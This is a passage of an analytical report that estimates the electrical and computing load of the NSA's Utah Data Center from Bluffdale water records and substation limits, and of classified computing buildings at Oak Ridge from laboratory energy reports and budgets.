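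The limit covers cooling as well as computers, and it may be lower than the equipment suggests. A site that must keep running during repairs has spare transformers, so an analyst who adds up the ratings of every transformer in a satellite photograph will get too high a figure. The 65 MW is the load that the planners assigned to the computers, and the substation's rating is probably higher.

The NSA had already run into such a limit at Fort Meade. LaPlante recounts a 2006 report by *The Baltimore Sun* that the agency, its local utility's largest customer, had used all the power the grid could supply and could not switch on several supercomputers it needed. The agency began looking at Utah at about the same time.

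The substation's fixed electrical limit caps how much computing the site can do with any one generation of chips. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, so the possible computing power rises as the NSA replaces its machines.

The NSA could get around the substation's limit by generating power on the site. Commercial developers in Utah are already doing this because the grid cannot supply them fast enough, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah’s massive data centers can’t get the power they need* (2026). Most of the new power will come from fossil fuels. A gas plant big enough to add much to the site's supply would be easy to see from the interstate, and it would probably need state approval for its emissions, according to the legislature's overview.

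### What a larger supply would look like

To raise the limit through the grid, the NSA would need new transformers and probably heavier lines into the camp. Utilities often wait years for large transformers, and the work takes place outdoors. The NSA would also need money from Congress, and such requests become public early, as one for a project at Camp Williams recently did.

The NSA's construction request for 2026, *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025), contained projects only in Maryland and Texas. The Pentagon's next five-year construction plan, which begins in 2027, includes $471 million in three installments for an NSA "Consolidation - Mission Facility" at Camp Williams. The government budgeted roughly $10 million per megawatt for electrical work on the original site. At that rate, $471 million could pay for the electrical side of a large expansion.

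The contract notice, as reproduced by FedOps, instead describes an administrative building with offices, conference rooms, storage, and some space for equipment and communications. SamSearch (2026) adds common areas and parking, and gives a construction budget of $375 million to $475 million, nearly all the money in the plan. The NSA already had analysts elsewhere in Utah translating intercepted messages, and "consolidation" may mean moving them to Camp Williams. The equipment space could hold some computers, but nothing in the notice suggests a new data hall or a larger power supply.

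## What the Utah site's water bills reveal about its load

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and the Utah Data Center gets rid of much of that heat by evaporating water. The city of Bluffdale meters the water it sells to the NSA for this purpose. Anyone who knows how much water the site uses can therefore estimate how much heat it produces, and from that how much electricity it draws. The NSA unsuccessfully objected to the release of the water records for this reason.

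### The dispute over the records

In May 2013 Nate Carlisle, a reporter for The Salt Lake Tribune, asked for local records about the data center. According to TheBlaze's *Why the NSA Tried to Keep Its Water Use a Secret*, he received them a few months later with the water figures redacted. In an undated letter to Bluffdale, David Sherman, the NSA's associate director for policy and records, objected that anyone who calculated the rate of water use could "ultimately determine the computing power and capabilities" of the site, and then "deduce how much intelligence NSA is collecting and maintaining".

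Carlisle made another request in December. The Salt Lake Tribune (2014) explained that Bluffdale refused because state law protects records whose release would endanger government property or programs, and because the NSA did not want the figures disclosed. Carlisle appealed to the State Records Committee, which at the time ruled on such disputes. He argued that water matters to everyone in the second most arid state, and that the NSA's wishes were irrelevant because the city had created and held the records. The public also had a financial interest, because the city was selling the NSA water at a discount. Gizmodo put the NSA's price at $2.05 per 1,000 gallons, while other large customers paid $3.25 for most of their water.

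At the hearing in March 2014, the city repeated Sherman's argument about computing power. The committee rejected it 5–0, according to the Associated Press' *Utah city ordered to release NSA center water bill*. One member, Ernest Rowley, said the water belonged to the public. DatacenterDynamics' *Committee orders Bluffdale to release NSA data center water records* reported that another, Patricia Smith-Mansfield, did not think the figures would put the NSA at risk. Carlisle had asked for daily water use, as well as correspondence and agreements with the NSA, according to the case's entry in the Utah State Archives' *State Records Committee Decisions & Orders*, but the figures that reached the press were monthly.

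Soon afterwards, the Bluffdale city council voted to hear records appeals itself, so anyone it turns down has to go to court. The city attorney said the change was unrelated to the Tribune's request, according to the Associated Press's *Bluffdale to no longer defer to Utah records panel*. Even so, the city has released water figures to reporters at least twice since 2021.

### What the bills show

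The first bills cover the last years of construction. FOX 13's *Bluffdale releases water bill for NSA data center* (2014) gives figures for 2012 and 2013, and the Associated Press gives figures for the following winter. The August 2014 figure comes from a news story that a blog reposted as *(Much) More water to cool servers means (much) more personal data* (2015). The Standard-Examiner's *Yes, data centers use a lot of water* and Grist, which worked with the Tribune, report figures for the two full years from records requests.

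| Period | Water used (gallons) | Average per day (gallons) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | 3.8 million | 123,000 |
| April 2012 | 58,000 | 1,900 |
| July 2013 | 6.2 million | 200,000 |
| December 2013 | 3.8 million | 123,000 |
| January 2014 | 4.9 million | 158,000 |
| February 2014 | 2.8 million | 100,000 |
| August 2014 | 6.6 million | 213,000 |
| June 2021 to May 2022 | over 128 million | 351,000 |
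| May 2022 alone | nearly 13 million | 419,000 |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | over 126 million | 345,000 |

Water use roughly doubled between the summer of 2014 and the spring of 2022 and has changed little since. No public figures cover the period between those dates, so the growth could have been gradual or sudden.

The city's records are a better source for the NSA site's water use than a much lower figure published elsewhere. Knox (2025), in *Thirsty data centers would have to report water use under Utah bill*, quoted a state legislator, Jill Koford, as saying that the site uses more than 23 million gallons a year, which is less than a fifth of what the city's records show. Koford's figure for another data center, Novva in West Jordan, was also far too low, at 85,000 gallons against about 3 million in the utility's records.

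The NSA's contract with Bluffdale slightly weakens the water bills as evidence. The agency must make a minimum monthly payment, which was about $29,000 in July 2013 and $32,000 in January 2014, and the city manager, Mark Reid, said this paid for more water than the agency was using. While use stays below what the minimum payment covers, neither side gains or loses money if the meter is wrong. A large error is still unlikely, since Bluffdale buys most of its water from a regional supplier and would notice if millions of gallons went missing.

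#### Why Utah's new reporting law will not help

In 2026 Utah passed HB 76, which requires large data centers to report how much water they withdraw each year. It applies to sites larger than 10,000 square feet that intend to draw at least 75 acre-feet, or about 24 million gallons, a year. The NSA site uses five times that much, but the law exempts data centers that were operating or under construction before July 1, 2026, according to the Utah Division of Water Rights' *Large Data Center Water Use Reporting*. The Utah Data Center is therefore exempt, whether or not a state could make a federal intelligence agency report. The division publishes the reports by September 1 each year, and the NSA site would appear among them only if the agency volunteered.

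A new data hall at Camp Williams might not appear either, because the process starts when a city or county considers a land use application, and the NSA may not need local approval to build on a military base. The law is fairly strong for sites that do report. Koford's early version would have hidden the names of individual data centers, but the final version makes them public, along with each center's water withdrawals.

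Hiatt's policy briefing *Data Center Growth* reports that the companion bill on electricity, HB 585, failed in March 2026. Records requests to Bluffdale therefore remain the best way to follow the site's load.

### From gallons to megawatts

In a cooling tower, warm water from the building trickles down through moving air. Part of it evaporates and carries heat away, and the rest goes back to the building cooler. Evaporating a kilogram of water at the temperatures in a tower takes about 2.43 megajoules (million joules) of heat. For the year to September 2025, the calculation runs as follows:

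1. The site used 126 million gallons, or about 477 million liters, which weigh 477 million kilograms.
2. Evaporating all of it would take 477 million times 2.43 megajoules, or about 1,160 million megajoules.
3. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, and a megawatt is one megajoule per second, so this is an average of 37 MW.

The same calculation for the year to May 2022 also gives 37 MW. Both results need adjusting before they can be used to estimate the site's load, because some of the water does not evaporate and some of the heat leaves without evaporating water.

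#### Water that does not evaporate

When water evaporates, its minerals stay behind, so operators have to drain and replace some of the water in the towers before scale builds up. Drained water removes very little heat, so the calculation has to exclude it.

In 2022 an NSA spokesperson told the Standard-Examiner that over the previous year the agency had returned more than 34.5 million gallons, about 27 percent of its water, to Bluffdale or the Jordan River. Since 34.5 million is 27 percent of 128 million, the returned water must be part of the total that the city metered. If the share was the same in 2025, the remaining water removed about 27 MW of heat. More of the water may have gone down the sewer. KSL's *New Utah NSA center requires 1.7M gallons of water daily to operate* reported that the builders planned to recycle a third of the water, and that share would put the heat removed at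 just under 25 MW.

Water for lawns, toilets and kitchens affects the estimate much less. Novva used about 2 million gallons on landscaping in a year, while it was establishing plants on a 100-acre property. If the NSA used 5 million gallons for its grounds and staff, the estimate would fall by about another megawatt.

#### Heat that leaves without evaporation

Some heat may leave the site without evaporating water. Correcting for this would raise the estimate, but it is a harder correction to make. In winter, cold air passing through a cooling tower takes up a good deal of heat just by getting warmer. Operators can also use dry coolers, which work like a car radiator and evaporate no water. If a quarter of the site's heat left in these ways, the estimate would rise from 27 MW to 36 MW, and if half did, it would rise to 54 MW.

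On a hot, dry afternoon, the air may leave the tower cooler than it entered, so the site evaporates more water than its own heat requires. Utah's summers are dry enough for this extra evaporation to offset part of the reduction in winter.

Seasonal differences in water use give some idea of the size of the correction. A data center's computers produce about as much heat in January as in July, but less heat escapes without evaporation in warm months, so a warm month is a better guide to the load than the whole year. In May 2022 the site used nearly 13 million gallons. With 27 percent of that drained, evaporation removed about 33 MW of heat, compared with 27 MW over the full year. The difference is about what one would expect if the towers ran all year and used less water in the cold months. In its statement, the NSA also mentioned returning water to the river in winter, which it would hardly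 need to do if winter cooling were dry.

#### A range for the load

Together these corrections suggest that the whole site drew an average of 25 to 40 MW in both years, most likely about 30 MW. The computers account for only part of this, because nearly all of a data center's electricity, including what the chillers use, ends up as heat in the cooling water. Dividing by an average PUE of 1.3 gives a computer load of about 20 to 30 MW. The NSA designed the site for 65 MW of computers but expected to start with 30 MW, so this estimate puts the site near its planned starting load.

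The low end of the range is more certain than the high end. The metered supply limits how much water could have evaporated, and the NSA has said how much it returned. No public record shows how much heat left through dry coolers, which the agency said in 2022 it was working to install in place of evaporative systems. A reporter said in KUER's *Wasatch Front data centers are thirsty for water, and in a drought* (2022) that the NSA was still only exploring water-free cooling, so the 2022 estimate is the more reliable of the two. If the agency had installed many dry coolers by 2025, the load that year could have been well above 40 MW.

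The method does not work for the construction period. For July 2013 it gives 21 MW, although electrical faults had kept the NSA from using the site's computers. Builders use water for mixing concrete, controlling dust, and filling and testing pipes, and most of the 3.8 million gallons used in January 2012 must have gone to such purposes. When FOX 13 showed the bills to Pete Ashdown, the head of a local internet provider, he said that an empty warehouse doesn't need cooling.

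#### A check from liters per kilowatt-hour

Engineers often express a data center's water use in liters per kilowatt-hour. Removing a kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation alone takes about 1.5 liters, or 2 liters if 27 percent of the supply is drained instead of evaporating. The most often quoted average for American data centers is about 1.8 liters. At that rate, the NSA's 477 million liters would correspond to a load of 30 MW, in the middle of the range. The agreement is partly luck, because the average includes both sites that evaporate a lot of water and sites that evaporate hardly any.

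A local comparison gives a higher estimate. Wes Swenson, Novva's chief executive, told the Standard-Examiner that his campus would need around 300 million gallons a year if completed with evaporative cooling. For a planned capacity of 120 MW, or perhaps 200 MW, that is only 0.65 to 1.1 liters per kilowatt-hour. The same rate would put the NSA site's load at 50 to 84 MW.

Swenson's ratio is too low to use directly because it divides the water by the most electricity the campus could take, and data centers that rent out space seldom run at full capacity. If Novva's average load were 60 percent of 120 MW, the ratio would be 1.8 liters and the NSA's load would again be 30 MW. Swenson's estimate of the water is also uncertain, since he later gave Grist a figure of 250 million gallons.

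### Why the site could not average 1.7 million gallons a day

Most articles about the site's water repeat a much larger number, 1.7 million gallons a day. It probably came from an early estimate, reported by KSL, of 1,200 gallons per minute, which is 1.73 million gallons over a full day. KSL added that newer estimates were closer to half that. It also wrote that the site "could require as many as" 1.7 million gallons, a qualification that later accounts often dropped.

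The site cannot use an average of 1.7 million gallons of water a day. Evaporating that much would remove about 180 MW of heat. Even if a third of the water went down the drain, evaporating the rest would remove 120 MW, well above the roughly 91 MW the whole site would need at its peak.

The other forecasts were lower but still far above what the site has used. The Army Corps of Engineers predicted 1 million gallons a day, and the Tribune reported a revised figure of 1.2 million. Michigan Public reported that the computers would "fry" without 1.5 million. If a third of the water is drained rather than evaporated, 1.2 million gallons a day would remove about 85 MW of heat, close to the 91 MW peak, and the Corps' 1 million would remove about 71 MW. Both figures are plausible for a full site in hot weather.

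Mark Monroe, an engineer whose firm designs data centers, gave the same explanation when the first bills came out. He told Data Center Knowledge that designers calculate the water needed in the hottest hour of the hottest day with every computer running, and that average use might be only 20 to 30 percent of that. He thought the NSA's low use probably meant that the site was not full and was cooling without water when the weather allowed.

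Monroe's rule is also the best argument that the load could be higher than 40 MW. The site now uses 345,000 gallons of water a day, which is 20 percent of 1.7 million. If 1.7 million gallons was the designers' figure for the worst day, the site could now be full. That is unclear, because Data Center Knowledge, citing the Tribune, described 1.7 million gallons as the most that Bluffdale could deliver, and a city may well build more capacity than its customer needs. A full site would also have to shed about two-thirds of its heat without evaporation, which is hard to reconcile with the water it used in May 2022 and returned in winter. Twelve monthly bills from one recent year would probably settle this, because a site that cools mostly without water should use very little from November to March.

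James Bamford concluded from the first bills that the center was probably "not up and fully running", because he thought the forecasts were unlikely to be wrong, he told the Associated Press. He was probably right, since the government did not finish the center until that May. But the gap between the bills and the forecasts was weak evidence, because even a finished, busy data center would have used much less than 1 million gallons on an average day.

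The minimum payments may be a better guide to what the NSA expected. At $2.05 per 1,000 gallons, $29,000 to $32,000 a month pays for 14 to 16 million gallons. If 27 percent of that water is drained, evaporating the rest would remove 36 to 40 MW of heat, about what 30 MW of computers would produce at a PUE of 1.3. This matches the planned starting load, but the match could be a coincidence, since Reid told FOX 13 that the amounts on the bills did not match the rate the agency was getting.

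### The same sum at other Utah data centers

A simple way to test the method is to apply it to data centers whose power figures are public. Three in Utah have published enough data for a rough comparison.

| Site and period | Water used (gallons) | Heat removed if all of it evaporated | Published power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Eagle Mountain, 2024 | 35 million | 10 MW | average load of about 114 MW |
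| DataBank (formerly C7), Bluffdale, June 2021 to May 2022 | 6.9 million | 2 MW | 10 MW design |
| Novva, West Jordan, October 2024 to September 2025 | 3 million | 0.9 MW | 30 MW design in 2022 |

Meta's campus is the clearest case because the company publishes its electricity use, which was more than 1 million MWh in 2024. An analyst who had only the water figure would have put the load at 10 MW at most, less than a tenth of the actual load. Meta's data centers generally draw in outside air and add water only when the weather is too warm or dry, so most of the heat leaves with the air. Between 2021 and 2024, the campus's electricity use rose nearly fivefold, while its water use only a little more than doubled.

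A water bill contains almost no information about the computers at a site that moves heat with refrigerant in closed pipes, as Novva and the DataBank building do. Novva filled its pipes once, with 55,000 gallons, and two-thirds of the water it now uses goes to landscaping. It cools its servers with outside air for about 4,000 hours a year. DataBank's larger Granite Point campus, also in Bluffdale, has 2.5 times as much data center space as the NSA's site and used 7.7 million gallons in the latest year, about 6 percent of the NSA's total.

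The method gives too low a figure in all three cases because none of the sites relies mainly on evaporation for cooling. There is good evidence that evaporation provided most of the cooling at the NSA's site, at least until 2022. The site has chilled water and cooling towers, and the agency returns water, as a site with towers must. The comparison still lacks a Utah site with cooling towers that publishes both its water and its electricity use. Aligned Data Centers used 80 million gallons at its West Valley campus in the latest year, more than any other data center in Grist's survey except the NSA's. If Aligned published its average load, outsiders could check the calculation against a site in the same climate.

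### How much the bills gave away

Sherman claimed in the letter that water use would reveal the site's computing power, and that computing power would reveal how much intelligence the NSA collects. Water use does give a reasonably good estimate of the site's heat output, which is the first step toward estimating its computing power. Outsiders can now say that the site was probably running at less than half its design load in 2022, which the NSA had not disclosed. The agency also improved their estimate by announcing how much water it had returned, presumably to show that it was a considerate neighbor.

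Estimating computing power from heat is much harder, because neither water bills nor electricity bills show what type of machine is running. If the NSA replaced disk drives with AI accelerators that drew the same power, its water use would not change. Sherman's final inference, about the amount of intelligence collected, is even weaker because outsiders do not know how much of the electricity goes to storage.

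The site's computing power may have grown since 2021 even though its water use has stayed flat. The NSA could have installed more efficient machines that give off the same amount of heat. The load itself may also have grown, if dry coolers are removing the extra heat.

The bills are more useful for spotting a large, sudden change in load. If the NSA had added 30 MW of AI accelerators and cooled them with its existing towers, its water use would have roughly doubled. The 2025 figure rules out such an increase, but the agency could still have replaced older machines with accelerators or added new ones cooled by dry coolers. As it moves away from evaporative cooling, its water bills will become as uninformative as Novva's.

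## The classified computing building at Oak Ridge

The city of Bluffdale meters the water for the NSA's computers there, but nobody publishes an equivalent record for Oak Ridge, where the agency's reported machines share a campus and its utilities with a large civilian laboratory. Most of what outsiders believe about the Oak Ridge machines comes from one article, James Bamford's "The NSA Is Building the Country's Biggest Spy Center (Watch What You Say)", which *Wired* published in March 2012. The article is mainly about Utah, and its account of Oak Ridge relies heavily on unnamed sources.

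### Bamford's account

Bamford dates the program to 2004, when the Department of Energy set up a center at Oak Ridge to build the world's fastest scientific computers. He writes that the work had two tracks, one in which scientists would publish their work and another in which the NSA would develop its own machine in secret. His source for the secret track was a former senior NSA computer expert, one of three people who described the program to him.

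The secret work went into Building 5300, officially the Multiprogram Research Facility. According to Bamford, builders finished it in 2006 at a cost of $41 million. It has 214,000 square feet on five floors, and 318 people worked there on code-breaking and other classified projects. Bamford gives no source for these figures. Former officials rarely remember an exact headcount, so he probably took the figures from a document.

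In 2009 the open program's machine, Jaguar, became the fastest publicly known computer in the world, at 1.75 petaflops. Bamford wrote that the NSA had built a faster one in Building 5300 and adapted it to break codes. His source was a former senior intelligence official who had helped oversee the program and who told him the agency had made "a big breakthrough". The article gives no speed for the machine, and Bamford was guessing when he described its design as similar to Jaguar's.

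The unclassified half of the story is easy to confirm. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL's journey to computing excellence had humble beginnings* dates the Department of Energy's choice of the laboratory to 2004 or earlier. The Jaguar supercomputer came online in 2005 and, after an upgrade, took first place on the TOP500 list in November 2009. The history does not mention a classified track, but that would be expected whether or not one existed.

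The claim was later repeated less carefully. In a summary of his article on the website of IRE, an association of investigative journalists, Bamford wrote that the agency's Oak Ridge scientists were working on a computer with "zetaflop speeds - a billion billion operations a second". But a billion billion operations a second is an exaflop, which is a thousandth of a zettaflop. A zettaflop machine would be about 450 times as fast as LineShine, the current leader of the TOP500 list. When Democracy Now! interviewed Bamford in March 2012, the presenter Amy Goodman introduced the NSA's code-breaking supercomputer as an established fact.

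Even if the former official was right and the building held a speed record in 2009, that is little help in estimating its capacity today, because a few dozen H100s would now match Jaguar's double-precision speed. The building's power supply is a far better guide.

### The NSA's response

The NSA neither confirmed nor denied the Oak Ridge claims. On the day *Wired* published the article, the agency sent the Deseret News a short statement, quoted in *National Security Agency not vouching for details about its Utah spy center* (Fidel, 2012). The NSA declined to "dissect any particular news story" and objected that this one relied in part on "the speculation of former officials and several unnamed sources". The rest of the statement was about Utah and the agency's general mission. The objection to unnamed sources is fair, but the agency could also have made it about an accurate story.

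General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, testified to Congress that month, and the web page for Ashbrook's broadcast links to a video of the hearing under the title "NSA Chief Denies Bamford Report". In the exchange quoted there, Congressman Hank Johnson asked whether the agency could find every email attacking Dick Cheney, the former vice president, over waterboarding. Alexander answered that the NSA could not do that in the United States. His denial was about intercepting email, so it has no bearing on Oak Ridge.

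### Whether a faster machine could break modern ciphers

Bamford suggested that the machine's target might be the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and the crudest way to break it is to try every possible key. AES keys have at least 128 binary digits, which allows 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Testing a key takes many operations, but even if it took only one, a machine with Jaguar's speed would need about 6 × 10¹⁵ years to try them all. On the same assumption, a true zettaflop machine would need 11 billion years, not much less than the age of the universe.

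Speed alone therefore cannot have been the breakthrough. To read AES messages, the NSA would have needed a mathematical weakness in the cipher that academic cryptographers had missed. Bruce Schneier, the cryptographer who writes the blog Schneier on Security, guessed within days of the article that the agency had not found one. He thought Bamford's source more likely meant ways around the cipher, such as exploiting weak passwords, faulty random-number generators or software bugs. He added that the NSA might have built special hardware to break 1,024-bit RSA, an older form of encryption that was still common.

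His second suggestion fits the story better, because it would require a very large computer. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues later argued in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015) that a related attack was feasible. Many servers used the same few 1,024-bit prime numbers when agreeing on keys with their users. An attacker could do one enormous calculation for each prime and then decrypt individual connections with little further computation. The researchers judged that the initial calculation was within a government's resources. An official could therefore have truthfully called a new computer a breakthrough against everyday encryption while AES remained secure.

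"Faster than Jaguar" may refer only to speed at code-breaking, which depends mostly on whole-number arithmetic that the TOP500 test does not measure. A machine with chips designed for one cipher could easily beat Jaguar at breaking that cipher and do badly at everything else, including AI.

### Building 5300 in the laboratory's own papers

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Annual Lab Plan* (2008) predates Bamford's article by four years. Its section on buildings lists where each line of work is housed. Building 5300 appears under computational science and engineering, alongside Buildings 5100 and 5600, and again under arms control and nonproliferation.

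The NSA therefore shares the building with the nuclear work, which must account for some of the 318 staff and 214,000 square feet, though how much is not publicly known. Bamford's mention of "other classified projects" and the word "Multiprogram" in the building's official name are both consistent with shared use.

The same plan supports parts of his account without mentioning the NSA. In it, the laboratory credits itself with an important role in "interagency efforts toward High Productivity Computing Systems", the government program that Bamford describes as the origin of the secret machine. The laboratory also proposes a new building, the Multiprogram Computational Data Center, for both classified and unclassified computing, and says its "multi-agency computing strategy" would need the space by mid-2010. This is good evidence that the laboratory wanted to do classified computing on a large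 scale. It also suggests that Building 5300 and its neighbors had little spare capacity.

#### What $41 million could buy

If Bamford's figure of $41 million is right, Building 5300 probably was not built with a very large power supply. That is about $190 per square foot, which is reasonable for offices or laboratories but low for a building full of computers. The electrical work in Utah cost about $10 million per megawatt, so at that rate $41 million would pay for 4 MW and leave nothing for the building itself. Even at the rate the NSA budgeted for its supercomputers at Fort Meade, which was less than $4 million per megawatt, the whole sum would cover only about 11 MW.

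However, the power and cooling could have come out of another budget. In 2007 the laboratory began upgrading the electrical and chilled-water systems on its east campus, where Building 5300 stands, to meet the growing needs of its computers. The NSA could also have paid separately for equipment inside the building, as it did in Utah.

#### The open computing building next door

The laboratory discloses much more about Building 5600, the Computational Sciences Building, which houses its open machines. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Computing Resources* gives the building's 2013 capacity as over 25 MW, with more than 40,000 square feet of raised floor and a PUE of 1.25. At that PUE, 25 MW would leave 20 MW for the computers.

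Jaguar drew about 7 MW, according to the TOP500 list of the time, or nearly 9 MW with cooling and other overheads at the same PUE. If the NSA built a faster machine from similar parts, Building 5300 would have needed at least that much power. A machine with specialized chips could have needed less. Building 5300 would have had enough space, since its total floor area is more than twice that of Building 5600.

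The method used for Utah, looking for a limit at the substation, does not work here. The substation that supplies Building 5600 is rated at 280 MW, more than four times the entire laboratory's average use. The laboratory could therefore give Building 5300 much more power without adding equipment at the substation, although it might need new cables and transformers nearer the building.

### Subtracting the known loads

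The laboratory's annual sustainability plan gives its total electricity use. It also gives separate figures for the high-performance computing centered on Building 5600, a particle accelerator called the Spallation Neutron Source, a research reactor, and a center for nanoscale materials, all of which need unusual amounts of electricity. Building 5300 is not one of these four. Subtracting their figures from the total leaves the electricity used by the rest of the site, which should include Building 5300.

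Oak Ridge National Laboratory published the full breakdown for fiscal year 2022, which ran from October 2021 to September 2022.

| Facility | Electricity used (MWh) | Average load |
|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | 223,442 | 25.5 MW |
| Spallation Neutron Source | 145,991 | 16.7 MW |
| High Flux Isotope Reactor | 14,746 | 1.7 MW |
| Center for Nanophase Materials Sciences | 4,139 | 0.5 MW |
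| Everything else | 180,465 | 20.6 MW |

These figures add up to 568,783 MWh. Elsewhere, the plan gives the laboratory's total as 569,783 MWh, exactly 1,000 more. The difference is probably a typing error in one digit, and it amounts to only about 0.1 MW of average power.

The result for the following year is almost the same. The *FY 2024 Site Sustainability Plan* (Goins, Miller and colleagues, 2023) reports a total of 561,051 MWh for fiscal year 2023, of which the four named facilities used around 68 percent. The remaining 180,000 MWh or so is an average of 20.5 MW. A newer edition, the *FY 2025 Site Sustainability Plan* (Miller, Sluder and colleagues, 2024), has data for fiscal year 2024.

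The remaining 20 MW is an upper limit on Building 5300's average load. The true load must be well below that, because the same 20 MW also has to run the offices, laboratories, workshops and pumps of a site with more than 6,000 employees and over 5.5 million square feet of buildings.

#### Narrowing the ceiling

A second set of figures in the same plans gives a tighter limit. The Department of Energy sets targets for reducing energy use in ordinary buildings, but the laboratory can exclude buildings and systems whose work requires a lot of power. In fiscal year 2022 the excluded group used about 76 percent of the site's electricity, including 68 percent used by the four named facilities. The other 8 percent, an average of about 5 MW, went to excluded buildings or systems that the laboratory does not name. In 2023 these unnamed buildings or systems used an average of about 4.5 MW.

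A building full of supercomputers is an obvious candidate for exclusion. If the laboratory excluded Building 5300 on those grounds, the building's load was at most about 5 MW in 2022. It might have been less, because the excluded group may also include leased buildings, which the Department of Energy removed from the energy targets in 2020.

If the laboratory instead counted Building 5300 as an ordinary building, its load would be part of the remaining 24 percent, or 15.6 MW. The ordinary buildings cover about 4.4 million square feet, so they used an average of 31 kilowatt-hours per square foot over the year, which is normal for a campus with many laboratories. If Building 5300 had used 10 MW of that, the others would have averaged only about 12 kilowatt-hours per square foot, which might be enough for an ordinary office but not for chemistry and materials laboratories.

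#### Where the subtraction could fail

The first risk is that the computing figure already includes the classified machines. Goins and colleagues write that the high-performance computing mission "includes" Building 5600, so it may include other buildings too. If Building 5300 is one of them, subtracting the computing figure also removes the classified load, which is what the subtraction is meant to estimate.

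The 2021 figures give a rough idea of how much power a classified machine there could have used. High-performance computing averaged 16.3 MW that year, before the laboratory switched on Frontier. The largest open machine at the time, Summit, drew about 10 MW at full load according to TOP500, or 11 MW with cooling. The other 5 MW or so went to smaller computers and data storage, and possibly to something classified. Since Summit did not always run at full load, the remainder could be 8 MW. Computing power use then rose by 9 MW in 2022, the year Frontier arrived, so Frontier could explain the increase without a classified machine.

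A more serious risk is that the laboratory leaves Building 5300 out of the total. The total is well measured, because the laboratory checks its electricity bills against meters where the supply enters the site. The laboratory also notes that federal rules on greenhouse gas accounting allow no exclusions "regardless of mission", so classified work should be in the figures. But Executive Order 14057, one of the orders behind these plans, allowed the Director of National Intelligence to exempt intelligence facilities. If the director exempted Building 5300, or if the NSA has a separate electricity account, subtraction would not reveal the building's load.

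A 10 MW machine that stood idle half the time would also have the same average power use over a year as a 5 MW machine that ran constantly, although supercomputers are expensive and their owners generally keep them busy.

If the published total includes Building 5300, the building's average load in 2022 was probably under 10 MW and may well have been under 5 MW. That would be enough to run a computer much faster than Jaguar, because chips had improved so much since 2009. It would also be well below both the 25.5 MW that the open machines used and the likely load in Utah.

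### What later reports could reveal

The laboratory's 2022 forecasts do not suggest that it was preparing for a large classified machine in its existing buildings. It expected open computing to grow to more than 52 MW by 2030, but everything outside the four named facilities to reach only 25 MW. Most of the growth outside those facilities was a single step of 3 MW between 2024 and 2025. The plan gives no specific reason for this step, but new laboratory and support buildings due at about that time may account for it.

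Later editions can show whether the increase happened and whether it was larger than planned, but they may contain less explanation. The Department of Energy's *Site Energy and Water Management Narrative Instructions* now require sites to comment only on figures that change by more than 5 percent in a year. For the laboratory's total electricity use, 5 percent is about 3 MW, so the laboratory might not have to explain an increase caused by a classified machine that draws less than that.

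The water figures in these plans also help check the estimate of Utah's power use. Goins and colleagues attribute 19 percent of the laboratory's water use in 2023, or about 127 million gallons, to high-performance computing. The NSA's Utah site used 126 million gallons in the year to September 2025. The laboratory's computers, which depend on cooling towers as the Utah site does, drew an average of roughly 26 to 28 MW, close to the estimate of 30 MW for Utah. This makes a Utah load of around 30 MW more believable, though the comparison is inexact because Tennessee is more humid and the two cooling systems may differ.

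The laboratory almost certainly knows how much electricity Building 5300 uses. Its meters typically record consumption every 15 minutes, and it uses the readings to divide utility costs among its programs. Not every building has a full set of meters, but a laboratory that charges outside agencies for their work would have good reason to meter this one. If the NSA is a tenant, the laboratory probably calculates the agency's share of the electricity bill.

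## The larger buildings planned at Oak Ridge since 2008

Since 2008 Oak Ridge National Laboratory has twice planned a building for classified computers much larger than Building 5300. It proposed the Multiprogram Computational Data Center in 2008 and probably never built it. In 2026 it began preparing to hire a builder for the Government Computing Facility, which would have more power than the NSA's Utah site. The laboratory's papers on the two projects do not mention the NSA.

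### The 2008 proposal

In April 2008, Oak Ridge National Laboratory expected to install machines of 10 to 250 petaflops within three or four years, and an exaflop machine in 2018. To house them, it proposed a building with 230,000 square feet for computers, 30,000 for offices, and 20 MW of power and cooling. The Department of Energy had approved "CD-0" for the project that March, the first in its series of approvals for large projects, by which it accepts that a need exists without committing money to construction.

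The laboratory hoped that private investors would pay for the building. The government would hand over about 30 acres, and a developer would construct the building by ordinary commercial methods and lease it to the laboratory. This arrangement would not have required an itemized request to Congress like the one for Utah.

Jeffrey Vetter, who led a computing research group at the laboratory, described the building at a conference in September 2009. According to Vetter (2009), in *HPC Landscape*, it would have 110,000 square feet of raised floor for classified machines and the same for unclassified ones, with shared power and cooling. (The slide has "110 ft2", evidently in thousands.)

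The best-known account describes it as an NSA project. Bamford (2012), in *The NSA Is Building the Country's Biggest Spy Center*, wrote that the agency had proposed two connected buildings, totaling 260,000 square feet, to develop an exaflop machine in secret by 2018. He cited a 2009 presentation to Department of Energy employees that described an "unassuming facility with limited view from roads". The name, size and date match the laboratory's proposal. But the laboratory, not the NSA, made that proposal and meant half the floor space for open science, so at most half the building could have been for the NSA. Bamford's two connected buildings may have been the classified and open halves.

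### How 20 megawatts could become 200

Bamford wrote that the center would eventually use about 200 MW, ten times the 20 MW in the laboratory's plan. Both figures could be correct, because the laboratory intended to finish 50,000 square feet in fiscal year 2010 and fit out the rest as the computers arrived. The 20 MW was probably for the early stages, and the 200 MW for a full building.

The power per square foot supports this reading. Vetter's slides list an existing "National Security Center" with 25 MW for 32,000 square feet. Data Center Knowledge reported that the laboratory's open data center had 18 MW for 20,000 square feet. The table compares these with the proposed building.

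| Space | Computer floor (square feet) | Power | Watts per square foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed center, whole floor at 20 MW | 230,000 | 20 MW | 87 |
| Proposed center, first stage only | 50,000 | 20 MW | 400 |
| Proposed center, whole floor at 200 MW | 230,000 | 200 MW | 870 |
| National Security Center | 32,000 | 25 MW | 780 |
| Open data center | 20,000 | 18 MW | 900 |

Twenty megawatts would have been far too little for 230,000 square feet of supercomputers. At the density of the open data center, that much floor space would need 207 MW. Bamford's figure is about what the new building would need if it were eventually packed as densely as the old one.

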